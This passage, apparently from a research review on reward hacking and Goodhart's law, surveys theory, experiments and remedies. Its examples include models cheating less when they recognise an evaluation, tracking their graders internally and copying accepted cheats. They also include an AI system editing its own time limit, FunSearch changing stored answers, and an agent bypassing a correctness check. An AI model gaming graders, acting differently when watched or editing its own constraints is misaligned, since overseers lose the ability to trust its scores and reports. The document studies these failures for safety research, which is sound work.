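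The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those that had not. The agents were not trained between the two problems, so the effect came from what they had read. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a large team will rarely cheat once one member has done so.

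### Whether the models recognise the test

A model that cheats less when it recognises an evaluation will look better in evaluations than in use. The experiment in peralice's post tested for this behaviour by adding one line to the start of a task that had a tempting shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
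|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the announcement, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But the gap between the two models was 23 points without the announcement and 46 with it, so half of the apparent 46-point improvement depended on the announcement.

The effect on a benchmark is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests, cheats at rate c₁ when it does and at rate c₀ when it does not. Its measured rate is

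q · c₁ + (1 − q) · c₀

Fable 5.2's rate was 7 per cent with the added line and 34 per cent without it. At those rates, a model that never recognised a test would score 34 per cent and one that recognised nine tests in ten would score 9.7 per cent, even if both behaved the same outside tests. This assumes that recognising a test has the same effect as the added line, which nobody has shown. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so its rate in real use could be higher than 34 per cent.

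Models can track their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning referred to grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easier to cheat in differently from those that were harder, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

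None of this establishes that Gray Swan's low rates are an artefact. The experiment with Fable 5.2 took a couple of days and tested one added line in one environment, and its author calls the results very tentative. The drop from 34 to 7 per cent may also have a more innocent explanation. The added line says that someone wants to measure the model's behaviour, and a model trying to be helpful might infer that a shortcut would spoil the measurement. Højmark's team met the same ambiguity when a model adopted the grader's preference, because it might have been trying to please users. They suggest that their method of opposing beliefs could be used to study other tendencies that awareness of a test would otherwise conceal, but they have not yet applied it to these newer models.

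## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder: theorems and controlled experiments

A developer can usually raise a system's proxy score by training it for longer or searching through more candidates. When the proxy is a reward model, the true score rises at first and then falls. Theorists have tried to work out when this happens in general, and experimenters have tested it by making agents more capable while keeping a flawed objective fixed.

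### A score with random errors

Suppose an engineer tests many candidate programs. Each score U is the program's true value V plus an independent error X, and both V and X follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the score:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

A program that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2, but a higher score still means a higher expected value, however far the engineer searches.

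This changes if the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. In the Cauchy distribution, half of all errors are smaller than 1, but about one in 160 is larger than 100.

| Score u | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 |

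With Cauchy errors, a program that scores 100 almost certainly got that score because of a huge error, and its expected value is barely above the average of 0. A program that scored 2 has a higher expected value, so the engineer would do better to pick that one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for an engineer who accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. If errors are heavy-tailed and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value of the accepted candidates back to the average of all candidates. If extreme errors become rare faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's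 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong Goodhart's law" for cases like the lower half of the Cauchy column, where a higher score among the top candidates means a lower value.

Errors that are independent of a candidate's value can leave a search with no gain, but they cannot make its result worse on average than a random pick, because a more valuable candidate always has a better chance of passing the threshold. For the result to be worse than random, high scores must be connected in some way with low value.

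### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection to a goal.

The engineer's problem is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form to deal with because one can discount the score. The engineer could correct her expectations by halving every score, but the ranking would stay the same.

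In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches situations where the measure no longer relates to the goal in the usual way. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. Sims's simulated swimming creatures are another example, because they evolved to twitch very fast in a simulation whose physics was accurate only for slow movements.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Gao and colleagues suggest how this could happen with language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

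Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A model that acts on its beliefs about its grader is closer to this case than a falling tower is.

These forms often occur together. Classifying them helps diagnose a failure, but is not enough to predict how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails.

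### Proxies that can never mislead

An ideal proxy would be safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total reward under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

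In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Switching to a plan that cleans more of those two rooms adds at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen, so the total number of clean rooms never falls.

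But this proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which gives it a proxy score and a true score of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which gives it a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. The second policy therefore has a lower proxy score than the first but a higher true score.

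The main theorem generalises this. It assumes an environment with finitely many situations and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, which means that somewhere in the set there is room to adjust every action probability slightly in any direction. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set and neither is constant across it, they must rank all its policies in the same order. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set. The only unhackable proxies there are those that agree with the true reward on every comparison and those that give every policy the same score. (The abstract mentions only the constant case, but doubling the true reward, for instance, also gives an unhackable proxy.)

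The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in situation s. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other, and an open set always has room for that change.

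The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. It does not extend to finite sets of policies, for which Skalse's team proved that some non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, the one the designer wrote may still be hackable.

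Under this strict definition, one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but a policy that did so while washing fewer dishes would make the dishwashing reward hackable. They also state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

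*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. Two models of an environment are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward, as Sims's simulator and real water would. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of safety holds, so an inaccurate simulator may still be usable for short plans.

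### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit part of what people want. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing at once. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four values. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the values can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and lowers both at the same rate to make room for the other two.

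| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximum proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first gains in revenue reduce diversity only slightly. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 more of the 100 available and lowers diversity by about 0.2 points. When revenue and engagement are both at 6, raising revenue to 7 uses 13 more and lowers diversity by 2.7 points. The proxy doesn't include this loss, so the system keeps optimising after the loss outweighs the gain.

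The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the conditions under which it can grow without limit. For any level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a compact, and therefore bounded, set, so that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually causes arbitrarily large harm, whichever optimisation method the machine uses. Diminishing returns, together with resource requirements that add up separately for each attribute and never become negligible, are enough to satisfy the first condition.

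These assumptions do not always hold. If a machine could increase the proxy without using anything that the omitted attributes need, omitting them would be harmless. One proposed remedy enforces this by requiring the machine to hold all omitted attributes constant, which is hard to do when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include, because a unit of resources adds the most utility when devoted to them. A person who checked the system at the halfway point would see that all four attributes were equally valuable at the margin, and could stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee improvement until that point, provided the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The person must also be able to see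 all the attributes, including those that were too difficult to put into the proxy.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a geometric explanation that does not depend on diminishing returns. They represent each policy as a point given by its visit counts, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and the angle θ between the true and proxy directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

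A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north-east as possible but follows an instruction to go east, which is 45 degrees off the goal. In the open field, every metre east also takes the walker 0.71 metres further north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that slants 60 degrees south of due east, and can get further east only by following it. Each metre along the fence gains half a metre east but loses 0.26 metres north-east.

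Training follows a similar path. If θ is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the boundary, the true reward rises at first. At each boundary the path turns, and it may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. Each turn also points the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the true reward is more likely to fall later in training.

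The explanation leads to a stopping rule for designers who know an upper limit on θ. They should stop when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepness of the proxy

The walker's threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71. The gain is 1 in the open field and 0.5 along the fence, so the rule stops the walker at the fence. It would also stop the walker there if the fence slanted 60 degrees to the north, even though each metre along it would then take the walker 0.97 metres further north-east. The rule uses only the size of the angle between the rewards, so it is set for the worst direction in which the true reward could lie.

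Karwowski's team tested this on small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 × 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Because they generated the rewards at random, the figure is not an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also gives no protection if the designer underestimates θ.

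### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build on this in *Correlated Proxies*, defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

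This sets a different threshold for harm. If the recommendation system had stopped after its true utility fell from 20 to 18, Karwowski and colleagues would count a drop of 2 points, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because 18 is still above the starting value of 16.

They prove a lower limit on the true reward of any policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

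true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If further training doubles the proxy gain but raises χ² to 16, this lower bound falls to −0.5, so the policy may now be worse than the base policy.

Developers of language models already penalise movement away from a starting policy, usually measured by the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show why that can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If the error in the reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², an error above one million occurs once in a trillion answers. If training makes such answers appear once in 100,000 without changing the relative frequencies of other answers, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence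 is only about 0.00015, so a penalty on it would barely discourage the change. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 100.

The two open reward models that Kwa's team examined seemed to have light tails, so this failure is more of a concern for future rewards than for those models. The team's reassuring theorems also assume that error is independent of value, which they consider unlikely in practice.

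*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw's definition and proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is weaker than Skalse's because it ensures only that the result will be no worse than the reference policy.

### Nine flawed rewards and more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was the first peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking, according to Skalse and colleagues. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying neural network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward separately.

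| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
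| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell as capability increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the change was sudden. The clearest example is the traffic agent that controlled a car joining a motorway, with average speed as its reward. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived. Suppose merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 27 metres per second and the joining car also reaches 27. The average speed is then 27 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stays stopped.

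Other measures of capability gave similar results. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy about the same but reduced the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that neglected smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table records no such fall for that proxy. The count of five therefore depends partly on which kind of capability the researchers varied.

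The result also depends on what Pan's team chose to call the true reward. In the diabetes case, larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin, and Pan's team counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more. Laidlaw's team later used a similar simulator but treated health as the true reward and a reward that emphasised the cost of insulin as the proxy. Most patients would probably agree with Laidlaw's team. If the diabetes case is excluded, all the remaining failures were abrupt.

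The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, so a weak proxy is not enough to explain the fall. The correlation was lower in trained agents than in agents at the very start of training, as expected from Laidlaw's definition.

The abrupt changes make monitoring difficult, since results from smaller agents gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each of the three detectors they reported had less than a 60 per cent chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

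Laidlaw's team reused three of these environments and added a language model and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. They compared the base policy with agents trained on a proxy both with and without a χ² penalty.

| True reward | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
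| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Using the same flawed proxy, every agent did much worse than the base policy without the penalty and better with it. The penalty has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions. In the diabetes and epidemic tasks, penalising only changes in the agent's actions produced no real improvement, because slightly smaller doses of insulin, for example, can take a patient far outside the healthy range if repeated for long enough.

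These are the best results from several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a designer may be unable to measure. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The team did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### When greater skill avoids the exploit

Greater capability does not always make things worse. When Pan's team rewarded the Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.)

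The false crafting table in Minecraft is a more instructive exception, because the agent that was already good at making real tables avoided the glitch and went on to make diamond tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that a proficient player takes about 50 seconds and 970 actions to reach a crafting table, so a few clicks in the recipe book are a much quicker alternative.

Some invented numbers show how skill can reverse the incentive. Suppose the agent manages the glitch 90 per cent of the time and a real table 30 per cent of the time, and each earns 1 point. A real table also gives access to 20 more points, which the agent collects with probability p. The glitch earns 0.9 on average, and trying to make a real table earns

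0.3 × (1 + 20p)

The glitch is better than the real table only if p is below 0.1. An agent that rarely gets any further therefore has no reason to give up the glitch, while a more skilful one does better without it.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers offered this explanation only as a hypothesis. The successful agent had trained on a narrower set of videos, so it was not more capable in every respect, but it was better at the particular skill that made playing as intended worthwhile. In NetHack, by contrast, better exploration seems to have led the agent to the hallucination exploit, where the false success ended the task with full reward.

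### When more optimisation helps, harms or changes nothing

Optimising a proxy harder is safest when the proxy ranks outcomes as the designer would, as winning does in chess. Optimising an imperfect proxy can also keep improving the result if the proxy's errors are independent of value and extreme errors are rare enough, or if the agent would lose more reward later by exploiting the proxy than it would gain.

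When rare, enormous errors dominate the highest scores, a long search can end with a result that is, on average, no better or worse than a random choice. The designer would then have done better to stop earlier.

Optimising a proxy causes serious harm only when raising the score reduces something else that people value. This happens when the proxy and an omitted attribute compete for the same resources, or when the agent moves into situations where raising the proxy works against the goal. The car on the slip road is an example of both, because it gave up its passengers' journey to raise everyone else's speed, which human drivers almost never would.

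A designer seldom knows beforehand which of these conditions applies, because the angle between the two rewards and the size of the rarest errors both depend on the true objective, which the designer was unable to write down. It is easier to measure how well the proxy and the true objective correlate on ordinary behaviour, but this does not show whether the correlation holds elsewhere. A more direct method is to have people judge a small sample of behaviour against the true objective as optimisation increases, and to stop when the results no longer improve. However, Pan's team found that behaviour can change abruptly as capability increases, so a good result at one level of capability is weak evidence about the next.

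## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they imply for specifying goals

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an RL agent to control the coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent used coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known to avoid this, but the agent did not. The physicists feared the strategy would eventually break the reactor and asked the team not to use it again. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it successfully.

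The table compares this case with nine of those described earlier.

| Case | Intended objective | Score | What the optimiser did | Where the fault lay | How people noticed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Walk or crawl | Average speed over ten seconds | Grew tall and fell over | Objective | The falls were visible in the animation | Let creatures settle before scoring |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Keep replication rates from rising | Replication rate in a separate test | Copied slowly only in the test | Environment | Rates rose in the main population | Measure rates in the main population |
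| Layzell's circuits | Generate a steady 25 kHz signal | Strength, frequency and steadiness over 2 milliseconds | Amplified radio signals from nearby computers | Objective and environment | An oscilloscope showed an unsteady signal | None; the researchers valued the result |
| Racing boat | Finish the race | Game points | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets | Objective | The boat never finished | None tested |
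| Robot hand | Grasp an object | People's judgements of video clips | Hovered between camera and object | Objective | Not reported | Add lines that show depth |
| StarCraft agents | Learn to fight | Battles won | Left the area, so the built-in AI took over | Environment | Researchers watched the battles | Stop the built-in AI from taking over |
| Tokamak controller | Hold the plasma without harming the reactor | Control of the plasma | Strained the machine with the wrong coils | Objective | Physicists saw which coils it used | Take away those coils |
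| AI CUDA Engineer | Write fast, correct programs for graphics chips | Speed, after a correctness check | Bypassed the check through a memory fault | Environment | Outside users retested the programs | Tighten the evaluation code |
| CoinRun agent | Get the coin | Touching the coin | Ran past it to the end of the level | Learned goal | Researchers moved the coin | Move the coin in a few training levels |
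| o3 checkpoints | Do what users and developers want | Graders' verdicts | Often did what it believed the grader rewarded | Learned goal | Researchers gave two copies opposite beliefs | None established |

### Unstated assumptions and cheaper routes

In each case, the designers relied on an assumption they had not built into the training. Sims assumed that a fast creature could keep moving, and the tokamak team assumed that a controller would not strain the reactor. Such assumptions are hard to list in advance because they rule out things a person would never think of doing.

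Some of the shortcuts that optimisers found scored higher than the intended behaviour, while others were only easier to learn. The boat earned more points by circling in the lagoon than by finishing the race. The robot hand earned no more by hovering in front of the camera than it would have with a real grasp, but hovering was much easier to learn. A designer who makes a shortcut score the same as the intended behaviour may therefore still get the shortcut, so the shortcut has to score lower.

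People discovered most of these failures by looking at the behaviour or measuring it another way, because the score looked good. At most, the score was suspiciously good, as with Feldt's aircraft brake. This pattern partly reflects how people collect cases, since a failure nobody noticed cannot appear in the table.

Inspecting a system's output is not always enough to detect a problem, either. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Casey Chu and colleagues used CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another, to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Training penalised any difference between the original photograph and the reconstructed one. A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, yet the reconstructions recovered details such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The network had hidden these details in the map as a signal too faint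 for people to see, so that part of the map looked plain grey.

### Differences that change the remedy

A designer can change a faulty objective or repair a faulty simulator, but has fewer options with a real machine because its physics can't be changed. The tokamak team could have penalised mechanical strain, but that would have required a way to measure it. Instead, they stopped the agent from using certain coils. This was quick and effective, but it also ruled out harmless uses of those coils.

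The remedy also depends on whether the optimiser can use a description of the goal. Sims's evolutionary algorithm could not have used a statement that he wanted walking. A language model can use such a statement, but it can also recognise and edit the code that constrains it. The AI Scientist, a system that plans, runs and writes up its own machine-learning experiments, had two hours for each run. When one experiment exceeded the limit, the system tried to change the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

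The model may have treated the time limit as an ordinary setting, in which case a clear instruction might have been enough. But some models cheat even after users tell them not to, so a developer should also keep the limit where the model cannot edit it. Stored answers need the same protection. Alex Novikov, who worked on DeepMind's program-writing system FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the system found where the correct answer was held in memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match.

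Some faults are visible during training and others appear only after a distribution shift. Anyone watching the boat in training could have seen it circling. The CoinRun agent behaved correctly in training, so researchers had to build new levels to find the fault. Højmark and colleagues mention the same problem in a network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays, which learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. More varied training can help with such faults if someone guesses which feature to vary. It may not help with reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward however varied the tasks are.

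These differences matter when judging general proposals for specifying goals, because each proposal deals with some kinds of fault and leaves others alone.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An RL agent normally optimises its reward function as written. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that the agent instead treat the function as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to cross grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, but forgets that it might encounter lava.

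The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in the environment they are thinking about:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is how well a robot following the written reward would do in that environment, judged by the intended reward, and β is how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one. If the training environment contains no lava, every value the designer might have placed on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about the intended value of lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

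The uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. In this example, with invented numbers, the robot loses 1 point per step and considers three values for a lava square equally likely.

| Value of the lava square | Six steps, through the lava | Ten steps, around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | +4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward goes straight through the lava, as it would if it optimised the reward as written. Planning for the worst case makes the robot go around, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that method.

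They tested the method in small grid worlds where the training map had no lava and the test map was 5 per cent lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain directly. It also coped with a version of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test. In that case, it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector. It still largely avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier's labels for each square (dirt, grass or target). The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that led to the same behaviour as the label-based reward, and also estimate how uncertain to be about that sum.

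The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold that its designer had forgotten to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. Their method also assumes that the reward is a simple weighted sum of features and that human error follows a simple pattern. The robot must solve planning problems while it works out the reward, which takes a lot of computation in complicated environments. These experiments do not show that the method works at the scale of a language model.

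A more basic limit is that inverse reward design suits faults that appear after a distribution shift, not those already present in training. The method assumes that the written reward worked where the designer intended to use it. If OpenAI had written the points-based reward for the CoastRunners course with the lagoon, that assumption would have been false, and the method would have treated circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. One version makes this assumption explicit by treating the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as demonstrations by the designer.

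*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method treats each reward as evidence and combines them into one. Designers have less work because they no longer have to find a single formula that suits every environment, but they still have to think of including an environment with lava.

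### Optimising less hard

Jessica Taylor proposed a different cautious approach, the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10 per cent when q = 0.1.

This limits how much more often the quantiliser can do something harmful. Since it draws from a tenth of the base distribution, no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. If a human would cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser would cause one at most once in 1,000, even if the disaster had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but an optimiser with a faulty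 measure of apple quality might pick the rotten one every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of a proxy score U and whatever the proxy leaves out. If the omitted part can only make things worse, and costs at most k on average when people demonstrate the task, then

true performance ≥ average U of the quantiliser − k/q

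Suppose k = 0.1, the top 10 per cent of demonstrations score 5 on average, and the top 1 per cent score 7. Choosing more selectively then raises the average score but weakens the guarantee, because the guaranteed performance is 5 − 0.1/0.1 = 4 for q = 0.1 and 7 − 0.1/0.01 = −3 for q = 0.01.

Carey's experiments are the best test of the idea among these sources. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy score for leaning forward, while its true score depended on moving forward and staying upright. An RL agent trained on the proxy leaned forward and fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned its proxy score for being far to the right, and it stayed on a hill. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

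Quantilisers did better than the RL agents in all three tasks. Compared with simply imitating people, they did worse in the car task and somewhat worse in pinball, the only task where the formal guarantee applied. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In that task, the people whose robots leaned furthest forward also tended to hop better, so copying the top 1 per cent meant copying better hopping. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

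The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilises each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilising once over whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of such plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from, and MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of distribution.

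Choosing the best of n answers from a language model has a similar limit, because it cannot make any answer more than n times as likely. In the reward-model experiments described earlier, true quality still peaked and then fell as n grew, so a limit on the harm does not show when to stop increasing n.

Developers more often limit optimisation by penalising departures from known behaviour. Carey points out that some ways of combining imitation with reward can cause unlimited losses, because they may choose an action that nobody has demonstrated and that no evidence shows to be safe. The χ² penalty in Laidlaw's experiments avoids this in principle, since it becomes infinite for such actions, and its experimental results were much better than those of Carey's quantilisers.

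All these methods give up some performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that quantilisers restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where the proxy is sound, and that their benefits are unlikely to justify the lost performance. This argument seems right for a company that wants an agent to outperform people, but weaker where one bad action could destroy the equipment.

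### Approving one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", restricts what an agent learns from rather than how well it may score. In ordinary RL, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to set up an exploit in one step and use it later. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed training each step only on its immediate results and an overseer's opinion of whether it was a good step. The overseer may consider the long run, but the training does not use what actually happens later.

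In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes them.

| First step | Chance that the program passes | Credit in ordinary RL | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 40% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Under ordinary RL, the agent learns to write trivial tests because its program can pass them more easily. MONA instead rewards the test-writing step with an overseer's rating of the tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. The agent still learns from test results when it writes the program, but it can no longer raise its reward by making the tests easier.

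*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar's team avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents this way, including on a task of this kind. Unlike many of the repairs in the table, the method did not require them to identify the exploit beforehand. But it would not prevent a single-step exploit, such as turning over a Lego block, unless the overseer recognised it.

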